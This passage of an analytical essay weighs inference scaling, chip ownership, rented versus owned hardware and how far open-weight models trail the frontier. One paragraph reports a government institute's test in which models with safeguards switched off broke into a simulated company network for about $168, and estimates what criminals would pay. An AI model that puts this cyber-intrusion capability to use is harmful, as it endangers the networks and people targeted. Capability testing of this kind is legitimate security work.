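In the deployment scenario, pre-training advances slowly and new abilities come mainly from spending more on each answer. An open-weight model is then worth less to the people who download it. A developer pays once for an improvement made through pre-training, and everyone who downloads the weights benefits, but users have to pay for long reasoning again with every question. Stolen weights lose value for the same reason. Ord's original paper concludes that open weights would become less important strategically. The GovAI version softens this to "somewhat" and adds an exception for anyone who needs high performance on only a few tasks, since they can afford the extra computing for those. Ord is thinking of weapons information,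 but a newspaper analysing one large leak would benefit in the same way.

The developer could also run fewer copies. A developer can serve a model on the same chips that trained it, and Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that a frontier cluster can run millions of copies at once. If each copy needs 100 times as much computing to reach the same level, the cluster can do only 1 percent as many tasks at a time. This would reduce the developer's power at launch. A city's server would lose the same proportion of its capacity, going from perhaps a hundred simultaneous tasks to one.

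*The Politics of Inference Scaling*, an essay from the months after OpenAI announced o3, argues that importing models gives a country no independence unless it also has the hardware to run them at full strength. It says that a country can stockpile oil, but that with AI "there are no strategic intelligence reserves". That goes too far, since downloaded weights are a kind of reserve for any task that needs only a little computing, but the argument is much stronger for the most demanding work.

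The essay and Ord disagree about whether this would help governments. The essay predicts that surveillance would become easier, because the best answers would come only from large clusters, which a state could control. Ord expects control to become harder, because inference, unlike training, can run in many separate places, and fewer developers would need a single enormous site. GovAI's version adds that export controls on chips and rules requiring cloud companies to identify their customers would be less effective. Both could be right, since a company with 50 small data centres could escape notice more easily than one with a giant plant, while a citizen with one chip would still depend on someone else's cluster for the best answers.

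Extra computing at run time would also cause problems for rules based on training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations falls below the EU's threshold of 10^25. By Ord's rule, giving it 10,000 times more computing at run time is equivalent to increasing its training compute by 2.8 orders of magnitude, so it would perform like a model trained with almost 10^27 operations.

In the training scenario, the developer uses the extra inference itself, before release. It lets a model think for a long time, trains a new model to give the same answers without thinking as long, and repeats the process. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each move the program searched through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind then trained the network to predict what the search would find. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, while the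 best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search its rating was 3,055, about the level of a human professional.

Those two ratings show fairly precisely how useful weights are without hardware. Someone who had AlphaGo Zero's weights but no computing to spare for search would have had a program that played at a professional level, far stronger than the random network DeepMind started with. The same weights with search were rated about 2,100 points higher. On the usual rating scale, that gap implies that the version without search would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with it.

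The reasoning used for the deployment scenario also implies that open weights become more valuable when the developer has already done the computing needed for the thinking. Each copy then takes little computing to run, so the developer can deploy the full number of copies, and a modest server can handle demanding work. But others can run the model on their own servers only if the developer publishes the weights. Ord warns that companies could greatly improve their internal models without outsiders knowing, because the EU's rules require oversight only once a model reaches the EU market. The GovAI report of October 2025 gives one reason for doubt, which is that no laboratory had yet visibly made the full cycle work for language models.

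In practice developers do both. The GovAI report says that xAI reportedly used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as for pre-training on its model Grok 4, apparently without a large improvement. The report treats this as weak support for the deployment scenario. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of the recent improvement probably doesn't rely on ever larger bills for each answer. If so, more of the value would lie in the weights than the deployment scenario suggests.

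### Pre-training starts to improve again

The deployment scenario assumes that pre-training models much larger than GPT-4 brings only modest gains, as reports from the leading companies suggested when Ord wrote. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026) with figures that allow a test of this assumption.

The figures are for pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of 25 percent gives a loss of 1.39, and 50 percent gives 0.69.

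OpenAI measured 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. Ord's premise fits the data well for most of the period these models cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at prediction than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

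Pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until that month and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. This means the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token grew by about 2 percent a year before the change and by 17 percent a year after it.

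So Ord's premise was right for OpenAI when he wrote, but it stopped being right within months of the GovAI report. It is less clear how long the change will last. Mowshowitz reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but mentions that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Another concern is that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, which could distort comparisons with the oldest models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, accepts the jump but reads it as a one-time recovery. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up its pre-training for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing all at once. That seems a good explanation of the sudden bend, and it would mean that nobody should extend the steep line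 very far.

Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. On 5 December 2026, METR offered the hypothesis that this may be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, the trade-off between training and inference compute varies by model, and Ord's 0.7 would have to be replaced by a separate value for each one.

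Anthropic published a loss curve two weeks after OpenAI did. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), notes that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan also writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

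An owner of hardware for running models therefore has to make up for a rival's better training methods as well as any bigger training cluster. If the rival's lead came only from a bigger cluster, the owner could estimate the lead from the number of chips, but a lead in methods is harder to see. A developer with better methods can train a much better model on the same hardware, and the older model then falls further behind on Ord's scale.

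Some improvements in method are available to anyone who trains a model. Patel and Han trained small models using the public recipes and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training about 12 times more efficient and better model designs made it about 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of about 44 times. But the experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and Patel and Han caution that data quality may matter less for large models. The experiments also don't cover what the leading companies know but haven't published.

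These rates allow a rough estimate of how much extra computing it takes to match the frontier with an older model. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite growth in frontier training compute of four to five times a year, and algorithmic gains of two to six times a year. Together, these increase the frontier's effective training compute 8 to 30 times a year. By Ord's rule, the owner of a model that is one year behind then needs about 20 to 130 times more computing per task to match the frontier. The owner of a model six months behind needs 4 to 11 times more. The estimate uses older growth rates and ignores plateaus and cheaper tokens, but it suggests that a six-month lag is manageable and a two-year lag is nearly impossible to make up.

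### From chips to agents

Matching the quality of a single answer is only part of the problem, because much AI use now involves many agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks with little supervision). An upper bound on how many agents a set of chips can run is simple to calculate. A model that uses 55 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, needs 1.1 × 10^11 operations per token. A modern data-centre chip might sustain 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second, around 30 percent of an H100's peak speed. At that rate it would produce about 2,700 tokens a second, enough for about 55 agents that each write 50 tokens a second.

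| | 100 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, at most | 5,500 | 55 million |
| Equivalent number if the model had ten times less training (27 times more computing per task) | 200 | 2 million |

A university or a big city could run a large server room with a hundred chips. One leading developer could plausibly have a million, given Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

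The real numbers are lower, partly because memory speed often limits a chip before arithmetic does. Long documents also add work, because the model has to compare each new token with all the text before it. Under the formula that Ellis-Mohr and colleagues give, a model with 60 layers, each with an attention output 8,000 numbers wide, would need almost 10^11 additional operations per token at 100,000 tokens of text. That would cut the count from 55 agents per chip to 29. Newer designs reduce this extra work, but 55 is still the maximum.

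Both columns of the table shrink in proportion, so the ratio stays at 10,000 to 1. If the owner of the million chips used them all in one contest against the server room, with identical weights on both sides, the difference would be equivalent to about 630 times more training by Ord's rule. The gains would probably level off long before that. The owner could still use the surplus chips to pursue thousands of lines of attack, or thousands of opponents, at once.

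In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent. Mathematics is unusually well suited to running many agents at once, because software can check a formal proof line by line and agents can build on one another's verified steps.

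A person with one home GPU could not have done this, but a university might have, in theory. At the maximum of 55 agents per chip, 10,000 agents need about 180 chips, and a server room with 100 chips could supply the same number of agent-hours in a week. OpenAI's model may be much larger than the one in the example, and the university would then need proportionally more chips or time. It would also have to pay for the computing used on problems its agents failed to solve. Still, more institutions seem able to obtain the hardware for this one proof than one would expect from the headline number.

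The university didn't have the model's weights. From the labels on OpenAI's loss chart, gw guesses that the agents ran either GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, or an internal model with the same pre-training. Under the rule, the server room's week of work would take six months with a model that had a tenth of the training, assuming the weaker model could find the key ideas at all.

In the other result, the amount of run-time computing hardly mattered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup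 error gave the models extra access at the start. But the network had no deliberately planted weakness, and both models had to do original security research to get in.

Under Ord's rule, making up for a tenfold shortfall in training on this task would cost 27 × $168, or about $4,500. Many criminals could pay that, and so could any city that wanted to test its own defences. The example of the 30-step job gives a reason to doubt that GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded with that budget. An intruder can easily tell whether it has got in, but often can't tell which earlier step was the mistake. The city could afford $168 far more easily than a hundred chips. It would need OpenAI's permission, though, because the institute ran its tests with the models' safeguards switched off, and OpenAI decides which customers get that access.

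## Who owns and who uses AI hardware

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A hundred H100s would be a big purchase for a city but only one part in 200,000 of that capacity. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

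Companies rarely disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI uses chipmakers' reported revenue to estimate how many chips were sold. It then divides those chips among the buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and spending figures. Nvidia, for example, has said that its five largest customers provide a little over half of its data-centre revenue. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI compares their top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind. By this measure, one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

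A count of H100-equivalents leaves out memory speed, which often limits how fast a chip can run a model. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold over the past year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Owners of older chips have therefore probably fallen further behind at running agents than a count of H100-equivalents suggests.

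A small owner's share of the world's AI computing capacity shrinks quickly. The world total roughly tripled in 2025, so anyone who bought nothing that year lost about two thirds of their share. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers sell each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s.

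The big five are less certain to keep increasing their share. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to these five. But at the end of 2025, everyone else still had only about 5.8 million H100-equivalents. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had around 550,000 of these, and the cloud company CoreWeave had about 850,000. The remaining 4.4 million or so belonged to Chinese companies, smaller cloud companies, and universities, governments and ordinary businesses that had bought data-centre chips.

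### Owners and tenants

Epoch AI's dataset on chip ownership counts a chip rented by a developer as the cloud company's. It doesn't apply strict legal tests of ownership, because outside investors have a stake in some data centres. A second dataset, released with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), counts the capacity each developer uses for research, training and inference, whoever owns it. The same chip can therefore appear under Microsoft in the first dataset and OpenAI in the second.

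| Developer | Capacity in use, December 2025 (median estimate, H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
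| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX |

The OpenAI figure has the best support. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates how many chips that could supply, given the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bill gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated its rival's capacity. Google and Meta don't disclose how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and their other businesses, and Epoch AI calls its own estimate for Meta "pretty rough".

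The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If buyers take three months to install new chips, around 16 million were in operation at the time, so these developers used a little under 40 percent. The rest probably went to recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller developers and open-weight models. Other people could still rent a good deal of capacity, though most of it belonged to the same five companies.

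OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent most of it, as a city might rent a server, so their suppliers could in principle put pressure on them too. Both companies have spread their business over several suppliers. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent a whole data centre, Colossus 1, from its competitor xAI. A city could also use several suppliers, but it couldn't offer any of them billions of dollars a year.

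### Research, final training runs and inference

In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and about half for research and development, which includes training. A year earlier, research and development had the larger share. An even split of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 would give each use around 900,000 H100-equivalents.

AI developers use only a small part of their research computing for the final training run that produces a released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate the share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024. The share comes to 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research spending when they went public. The rest of the spending went to experiments, generating artificial training data, and models the companies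 never released.

Denain and Wu estimated these percentages by dividing the operations in each training run by a chip's useful speed, multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price, and comparing the total with reported spending. The error margins are wide. One video model accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's training cost, and without it MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent. But all three companies spent most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs, even though OpenAI's budget of $5 billion was more than twenty times the size of either of the others.

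If OpenAI's 2024 share still held in 2025, final runs took only about 5 percent of its total spending on computing, and serving users took ten times as much as final runs. A cluster big enough for one frontier run would therefore not make its owner a frontier developer, because the owner would also need the capacity to work out what to train. A follower might need much less of that extra capacity if it learned from the leaders' results. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so the evidence from these companies is inconclusive.

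### Moving capacity from one job to the other

A large developer can use many of the same chips for both training and inference, so its inference capacity is also a reserve for training. If OpenAI decided that a new model was urgent, it could slow its service to customers and give researchers the chips. It would lose revenue and annoy users, but it wouldn't have to buy more chips. It could also move chips from training a model to running thousands of agents.

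But developers don't control all the chips that run their models. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models on its own servers, which may have had up to a quarter as much capacity as OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI probably can't order Microsoft to turn those servers over to research.

An owner of a few chips has the same freedom in principle, but can't use it to train a frontier model because the training run takes too much arithmetic. The table shows how long different holders would take to perform 10^26 operations at 30 percent of their chips' top speed. That number of operations is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. The laptop's top speed is 27 trillion operations a second, which *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025) gives for an Apple M3 Pro. LUMI is a public supercomputer in Finland with 11,912 AMD chips,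 and the calculation generously treats each one as equal to an H100.

| Holder | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| One fast laptop | About 390,000 years |
| A server room with 100 H100s | About 106 years |
| LUMI | About 11 months |
| Colossus 1, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents | About 13 days |
| OpenAI's research half, with about 900,000 | About 4 days |

These times assume that the chips in each row could work together on one model without delay, which is unrealistic for the last row because OpenAI's chips are spread across many data centres. Even with perfect connections, the city could not threaten to train a competitor to the frontier model. Its server room can fine-tune a model, train a small one, or run a large one for its staff.

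### What households, small firms and public bodies have

Epoch AI counts only data-centre chips from a handful of designers. Its totals exclude phones, laptops and gaming computers, so they do not measure how much computing capacity households hold.

*Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) estimates the combined computing power of phones made from 2020 to 2024 by multiplying typical chip speeds by the number of phones. The result is 9,278 exaflops, or about 9.3 × 10^21 operations a second. The paper rates an H100 at 59.3 trillion operations a second, which makes the phones equal to 156 million H100s, several times the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second because it counts 8-bit arithmetic, and dividing by that number gives only 4.7 million H100-equivalents. The second figure is probably too low, since phones also speed up at lower precision,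 but the range is too wide to treat either figure as a measurement.

An older estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), put capacity at about 4 × 10^21 operations a second, based on the size of the whole GPU market. It doesn't separate home gaming cards from chips in data centres.

If 200 million households each owned a computer that could run a useful model and was as fast as the laptop in the table, together the computers could do 5.4 × 10^21 operations a second. The 200 million figure is an assumption, not a survey result. This capacity equals that of 2.7 million H100s at 8-bit speed, or 5.5 million at 16-bit speed, which is half as high. Households would then have roughly 1.6 to 3.1 times the capacity OpenAI used at the end of 2025. With 20 million such computers, they would have a tenth of that.

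So households together quite possibly have more computing power than any one AI developer. *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* goes further and calls the world's phones and laptops comparable to the cloud. But each household in the calculation has only a small fraction of the computing power of one H100, and limited memory restricts what it can do with that. A laptop sold with 32 to 64 gigabytes often has 10 or less free for training while other programs are running. At four bits per weight, 10 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 20 billion weights, though closing the other programs frees more memory.

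For a person who wants to use AI to read a contract in private, only the quality of the model that fits on their own computer matters. The combined capacity of all 200 million computers would matter if households tried to act together, for instance by pooling their hardware.

Governments currently restrict household hardware much less than data-centre hardware. *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that US export controls cover many of the faster data-centre chips but none of the MacBook chips it examined. It presents this as a security problem because such laptops can run many advanced and potentially dangerous models. The difference also means that a laptop may be easier to get than a server in countries under chip controls.

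Public bodies are hard to find in the ownership data. Nvidia made 15 percent of its 2025 data-centre revenue from what it calls "sovereign AI", but while governments promote these projects, companies mostly own the hardware. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell under this label. It finds that they offer more domestic control but often "reconfigure" a country's dependence. For example, a ministry that replaces a foreign chatbot with a foreign company's server in a local building gains some control but still depends on the company.

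Some public institutions have their own capacity. Older scientific supercomputers mostly weren't designed for training AI, but Lehdonvirta and colleagues think LUMI is large enough that it may be a serious alternative to the commercial cloud for developing AI. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code. Few cities could train such a model alone, but a group of universities with a national supercomputer evidently can, at least below the frontier.

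### How people use open-weight models

OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI hosts, publishes rankings of the models its customers choose. In August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. An open model also led in number of requests for the first time that month, when DeepSeek overtook Google, which had been first for 51 weeks.

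These rankings cover only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, so they leave out people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who like to compare prices and switch. The rankings are good evidence that open-weight models are popular with such customers, but they can't show that most AI use has moved to open weights.

These data also don't cover self-hosting. They include only requests sent to someone else's server, so they miss models running offline on a laptop.

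Mozilla's report also includes a 2026 survey of developers, run with the research firm SlashData. Among respondents, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production, meaning use by customers or staff. Many developers apparently try an open model, then either deploy a closed one or never finish the project.

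Respondents most often named the cost of infrastructure or computing as an obstacle (27 percent), followed by security, privacy and compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent) and the difficulty of deployment (23 percent). With about 1,400 respondents, the order of the first two could easily be due to chance. Only 17 percent complained that the models weren't good enough.

Mozilla attributes the gap to a lack of good tools. Its main evidence is that large companies, which can afford hardware, were no better at getting open models into production relative to their size, although size did help with closed models. Developers who had given up on open models also mentioned operational trouble more often than those who stayed, but they didn't mention cost more often. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and has an interest in finding a problem that better software could fix. Still, the comparison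 by company size is a fair argument, and it suggests that free chips alone wouldn't give a small city a working system, since someone would also have to install the model, keep it secure and repair it, even at weekends.

Neither source establishes how much open-weight use runs on rented hardware. Rented servers probably handle most tokens, because the largest open models need several data-centre chips, cloud companies own most of those chips, and the big clouds all offer open-weight models. Local use may be growing. Futurum Group's *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* treats repeated sell-outs of Apple's Mac mini as a sign that people are buying computers to run AI at home. This is weak evidence, because a sell-out can also mean that Apple made too few.

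Some of the most independent uses of AI need very little hardware. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone, without a signal. Such uses would barely show up in token statistics, even if those statistics included phones.

### What renting protects

A tenant with open weights can move its model and fine-tuning to another host, but it needs at least one willing host and may lose service during the move.

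A price rise by itself weakens this protection only slightly. Epoch AI reports that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30 percent in 2026. In the earlier example, an open model was worth 80 to the city and cost 10 to run. A 30 percent increase would raise the cost to 13, leaving the city with 67 instead of 70.

A shortage would be more serious. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three to four times a year, while demand is growing about ten times. OpenAI and Anthropic can sign contracts years ahead for whole data centres. A city that rents by the hour might find that no host has chips available when it needs to switch, or that the price is many times higher. Epoch AI illustrates how far this could go with a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's capacity. If their capacity quadruples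 each year while the world's triples, they will use around 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI doesn't present this as a forecast, and a shortage of money or chips might stop the process much sooner.

Owning a server protects the city from that kind of shortage, at least until the server wears out. But the city pays for the chips even when nobody is using them.

### Where the chips are

A host's location determines which government can most easily give it orders. Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map these locations for the commercial cloud. In October 2023 they listed all 187 regions (clusters of data centres) of six large American and Chinese cloud companies and recorded which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each. They interviewed ten experts to help explain the pattern.

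Only 39 countries had any of these regions, and 30 had regions with the AI chips the study looked for. China had 27 such regions and the United States had 22, which together is almost as many as the rest of the world had. The H100, then the newest chip, was available in eight American regions and one Dutch one. Seventeen countries, the "Compute North", had the A100 or the H100, which suit training. Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the V100 from 2017, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues consider more suitable for running models.

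Experts suggested that chips for running models are more geographically spread out than chips for training them, because users notice a delay when the server is far away, while a training job can move to another continent without much loss. A country in the Compute South could therefore decide which AI systems run on its local cloud, but would have little influence over how developers train them. The capacity to run models gives leverage to both the government and users, and the two may want different things.

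The map is three years old. It counts regions, not chips, and one region could have a hundred times as many chips as another. It also leaves out Google's own chips and private data centres. The sharp division between countries is still probably real, since the interviewees thought American regions also had more chips of each type.

Russia and Iran, both under Western sanctions, had no AI chips from any of the six companies. Renting fails altogether in these countries because a customer refused by one company can't turn to another.

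Locating a data centre inside a country doesn't remove foreign influence. Under the US Cloud Act of 2018, American law enforcement agencies can use warrants to demand data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. If a European city rents chips in its own suburbs from an American company, both the US government and the city's national government can seek its records.

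## How good the models are that people can run themselves

A city that owns its server doesn't depend on a foreign host, but it can run only models that someone has published and that fit in the server's memory. In the earlier bargaining example, the city valued its own model at 80 and the hosted model at 100. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, give some idea of how realistic those values are. Researchers usually turn the scores into a capability lag, the time since the best closed models were only as good as today's best open-weight model.

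### How researchers compute a lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures a model's lag as the number of days between the day its developer published its weights and the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

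Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December. Earlier leading models had lags in the same range at release: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 days for Kimi K3.

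An open model compares best with the frontier on the day it is released. If a new leading open model came out every 100 days, each 64 days behind at release, the lag would grow to 164 days just before the next release. The average lag, which better reflects an owner's experience over time, would be 114 days, or nearly four months.

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

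This figure depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the scores are uncertain. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6, with a plausible range from about 148 to 159. To allow for this, Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as caught up if the model scored higher than the closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If the open model must instead have the higher ECI score, the average lag rises to six months.

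The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four months is therefore roughly the shortest lag consistent with the data, and a city planning its fallback should probably assume six or seven months.

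### Which models fit on which machines

A weight (also called a parameter) stored at four bits takes half a byte. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, so it needs about 550 gigabytes, not counting working memory. An owner would need 18 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each to hold the weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At four bits each, they need about 1,400 gigabytes.

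Working memory reduces the room for weights. Epoch AI calculated by how much in August 2025 for Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory. The intermediate results for 8,000 tokens of text take about 7 gigabytes and the software takes about 2 more, which leaves 23 for weights. In practice, 4-bit formats use about 0.54 bytes per weight, so the largest model that fits has around 40 billion weights. If the model reasons for 20,000 tokens, the intermediate results grow to about 16 gigabytes and the limit drops to about 25 billion weights. An owner who wants to make up for a model's weakness with longer reasoning may therefore have to use a smaller, less capable model.

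The table ignores working memory, so its limits are generous.

| Hardware | Memory | Most weights it could hold at 4 bits | A model that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | 16 billion | Qwen3-4B, 4 billion |
| Gaming card (RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 64 billion | Qwen3-32B, 32 billion |
| Desktop computer (Mac Studio with M4 Max chip) | 128 GB | 256 billion | gpt-oss-120b, 120 billion |
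| Server with eight H100s | 640 GB | 1.3 trillion | Amazon Ergo, 1.1 trillion |
| Server with eight B200s | 1,536 GB | 3.1 trillion | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion, but only just |

A city's server room with 100 H100s has 8,000 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for several copies of either of the two largest models. Memory therefore hardly limits which published models a city can use, but a person at home doesn't have enough to run most of the best ones.

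Compressing a model to four bits also lowers its accuracy somewhat. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Stanford University and the company Together AI, compressed eight models and found that each halving of precision lowered their scores by about 2.5 percentage points. On a test of graduate-level knowledge, Qwen3-14B fell from 54.5 percent at 16 bits to 49 percent at four bits. The much smaller Qwen3-4B scored 48.5 percent without compression and needs about as much memory (8 gigabytes, compared with 7 for the compressed Qwen3-14B). In this case, the compressed larger model was barely more accurate than the uncompressed smaller one.

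Amazon Ergo is faster than its size suggests because it uses only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token. Models of this kind contain many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small part of the network picks a few of them for each token. At four bits per weight, Ergo needs 27.5 gigabytes read per token, so a B200, which reads 8,000 gigabytes a second, could produce at most about 290 tokens a second. If the chip had to read all 550 gigabytes, the limit would be about 15. All the experts must still stay in memory, because the next token may need different ones.

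A Mac Studio reads 546 gigabytes a second from memory, which would produce about 20 tokens a second from Ergo if the machine had enough memory to hold the model. An owner could leave most of the weights on a disk, but even a fast drive reads only about 7 gigabytes a second. Each token would then take about four seconds, and a thousand-token answer would take more than an hour. That might be acceptable for one important question left to run overnight, but it is too slow for a conversation.

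### How far each kind of machine trails the frontier

In September 2026, Mozilla used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to compare the best scores at each hardware tier. The best open-weight model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model. The best model that fits on one server was about ten points below the top score, and the best that fits on one GPU was 23 points below.

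Mozilla doesn't convert these gaps into months, but scores from June 2026 on nearly the same index allow a rough conversion. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 60 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 at 51, about the level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months before GLM-5.2. A model ten points below the top would therefore be about as good as GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, six months before Mozilla's comparison.

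Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that the best models that run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It fitted one trend line to these models and another to the best models overall, then measured the average distance between the lines. The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index, a little over seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people choose the better of two answers.

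Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for specific benchmarks, so the lag in practice may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, and for ordinary use a year is probably a safer assumption than six months. But local models were improving faster on LM Arena, by 125 rating points a year against 80 for the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, contains no newer estimate for gaming cards, so the 2025 figure may no longer hold. Mozilla's 23-point gap is more recent, but it covers any single GPU, which may cost much more than a gaming card.

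Phones are further behind. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B on an iPhone 16 Pro, where it answered 38 percent of their test questions correctly and took 37 seconds per question. On a Mac Studio, the same model at the same precision answered 44.5 percent correctly and took 3.5 seconds per question. The phone used a different compression method, which lost more accuracy, and it had very little memory to spare.

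### A million ordinary questions

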